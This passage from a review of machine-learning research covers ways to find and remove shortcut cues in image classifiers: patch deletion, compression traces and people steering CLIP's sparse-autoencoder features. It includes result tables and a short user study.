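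A person can then decide which cluster shows a shortcut, or a formula can select one. The formula favours a cluster where most images share a label and the classifier is confidently right about those images but confidently wrong about the rest. It always selects one of the two clusters, so without human review the method may delete patches even when the classifier has no shortcut.

For each new image, a nearest-neighbour rule marks the patches that resemble those in the chosen cluster. The method deletes them before the first transformer layer, which is possible because a transformer accepts any number of patches. This does not require changing the weights, but Kuhn and colleagues also retrain the last layer on images with the patches deleted. They tested the method on skin lesions with bandages, knee X-rays with a letter tag, and photographs of cartons and storage boxes with Chinese watermarks.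 The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | No repair | Patches deleted | Deleted, last layer retrained | Last layer refitted with group labels | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 51.7 | 61.0 | 74.7 | 59.3 | 66.3 |
| Knee X-rays | 37.3 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 41.7 | 40.0 |
| Boxes | 69.0 | 75.0 | 87.0 | 80.3 | 72.0 |

Average accuracy also rose on all three datasets. Deletion alone nearly solved the problem on the knee X-rays, where the tag is small, separate from the joint and easy to recognise. The method deleted at least one patch from every image with a tag and none from the others. On the skin lesions, it deleted patches from 90% of the images with a bandage, but accuracy rose by only 9 points. Part of the bandage may have remained, or the lesion itself may have been hard to classify.

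The comparison with methods that use group labels is less impressive than it looks, because group labels are of little use when a group has so few images. Only 10 of the 2,000 malignant training images had a bandage, and the validation set was a tenth of the size with a similar mix, so it had about one. The patch-deletion method can learn what a bandage looks like from benign images with bandages, which are common.

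In a separate test of whether the captions were useful, 50 people read three language-model summaries for each dataset and chose the one that most likely described a shortcut. They were right 91% of the time, compared with 51% expected by chance. But the summaries all came from the cluster that the formula had already chosen, so participants only had to recognise a shortcut rather than discover one. On CelebA, Kuhn and colleagues found several cues at once, including neckties, jewellery and the colour of clothes, and report that removing one made the model switch to another.

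### Retraining without naming the cause

Other methods use what they find to change the training data or the weights. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) looks for shortcuts in a network's representations of images without group labels, then retrains the network not to rely on those shortcuts. *S²COPE* found coloured patches in some skin-lesion images. Removing those images and retraining a linear classifier reduced the error rate caused by such patches only from 74.9% to 59.9%.

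An engineer can also try to generate group labels automatically and use them in an ordinary repair. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested this with Spectral Relevance Analysis, which groups images with similar heatmaps of the regions that influenced the prediction. The analysis had difficulty with complex cues and very small minority groups.

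The most consistent method in that study, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, does not need group labels. A generative model changes each training picture just enough to flip the classifier's answer, and a person or a trusted model judges whether the object has really changed class. If only the bandage has disappeared and the lesion is the same, the method adds the edited picture to the training set with its original label. That person or model has to recognise the object but doesn't have to suspect the bandage beforehand. One of the study's two authors also developed this method, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

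### Cues that people cannot see

Captions and galleries of typical patches help only if a person can recognise the cue. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studies traces that cameras and image compression leave in the pixels. These traces can become shortcuts because people photograph different subjects in different ways. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

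To test whether these correlations cause the reliance, the researchers assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG compression settings and varied how often its images used that setting. The stronger the correlation, the more the trained ResNet-50 relied on compression to recognise objects. With strong correlations, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images compressed according to the same pattern. The network also became better at detecting traces that training did not specifically reward, such as resizing and camera make.

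The researchers also tested a repair that leaves the original network unchanged. They added a linear layer after the final representation and trained it against a second classifier that learned to predict the compression setting. The layer was trained to make those predictions as uncertain as possible while keeping the representation close to the original. This made a variety of models less sensitive to compression, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. It also made them less sensitive to other traces, unlike in the Whac-A-Mole experiments. On sketches and other unusual images, accuracy often improved in the most sensitive models but sometimes fell in less sensitive ones, such as DINOv2.

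This repair needs no manual labels because the researchers compress the images themselves and know each setting, but somebody still has to suspect that compression matters. Stojnić and colleagues do not report worst-group accuracy, so the benefit for minority groups is unknown.

In medical images, a network may rely on signs of a patient's sex that doctors cannot see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) looks for the regions involved by comparing the suspect network with two others, one trained for the same task on balanced data and one trained to predict sex. If the suspect network's most important regions resemble the sex classifier's more than the balanced network can explain, the suspect network may be using sex as a shortcut. The method finds regions that people would overlook, but it needs labels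 for the suspected attribute.

### People steering single images

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when they can steer a model directly. They recruited eight machine-learning researchers and engineers, only one of whom had used steering before. In sessions of about 40 minutes, participants examined images that CLIP had misclassified. They first saw a list of SAE features ranked by their influence on the prediction, with example images for each. They then received a slider for each feature, which let them switch the feature off, leave it unchanged or double its strength.

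The first task involved a typographic error, in which CLIP classified an image by the text written on it instead of the object shown. The second involved a gender bias, in which replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job towards a lower-status one.

| Task | Recognised the problem | Identified the responsible feature | Corrected the prediction | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
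| Text on the image | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 2.1 |
| Gender bias | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1.5 |

The gender task took fewer attempts, but it always came second, so practice may explain the difference. The individual counts for this task average 1.5 attempts, which matches the study's text, although its table lists 1.3.

One participant corrected the typographic error on the fourth attempt without recognising the problem or identifying the responsible feature. This was possible because participants could see the correct label and try settings until the prediction matched it. A setting that corrects one image moves that image across the decision boundary, but many unrelated settings may do the same.

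Another participant corrected the same kind of error by amplifying features for bananas and cities until CLIP answered "Banana" and "Berlin". That setting would not correct a mislabelled apple. Switching off the features that respond to text is more likely to work on other objects, as it did when Joseph and colleagues tested it on whole datasets. Either method can correct a single image, so to repair the model, an engineer would have to keep the setting the same and test it on new images, including ones without text.

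Three participants warned that corrections to individual predictions might not generalise, and three worried about unintended effects on other features. One suggested displaying a global score beside the sliders, so that users could weigh a local correction against its effect on the rest of the model.

Labarta and colleagues caution against expecting the same success with subtler failures. Both cues were easy to see in the photographs. Every participant corrected both errors, so the study cannot show how much the tool helped. One participant asked for a harder test, with an error that people could not work out from the image alone.
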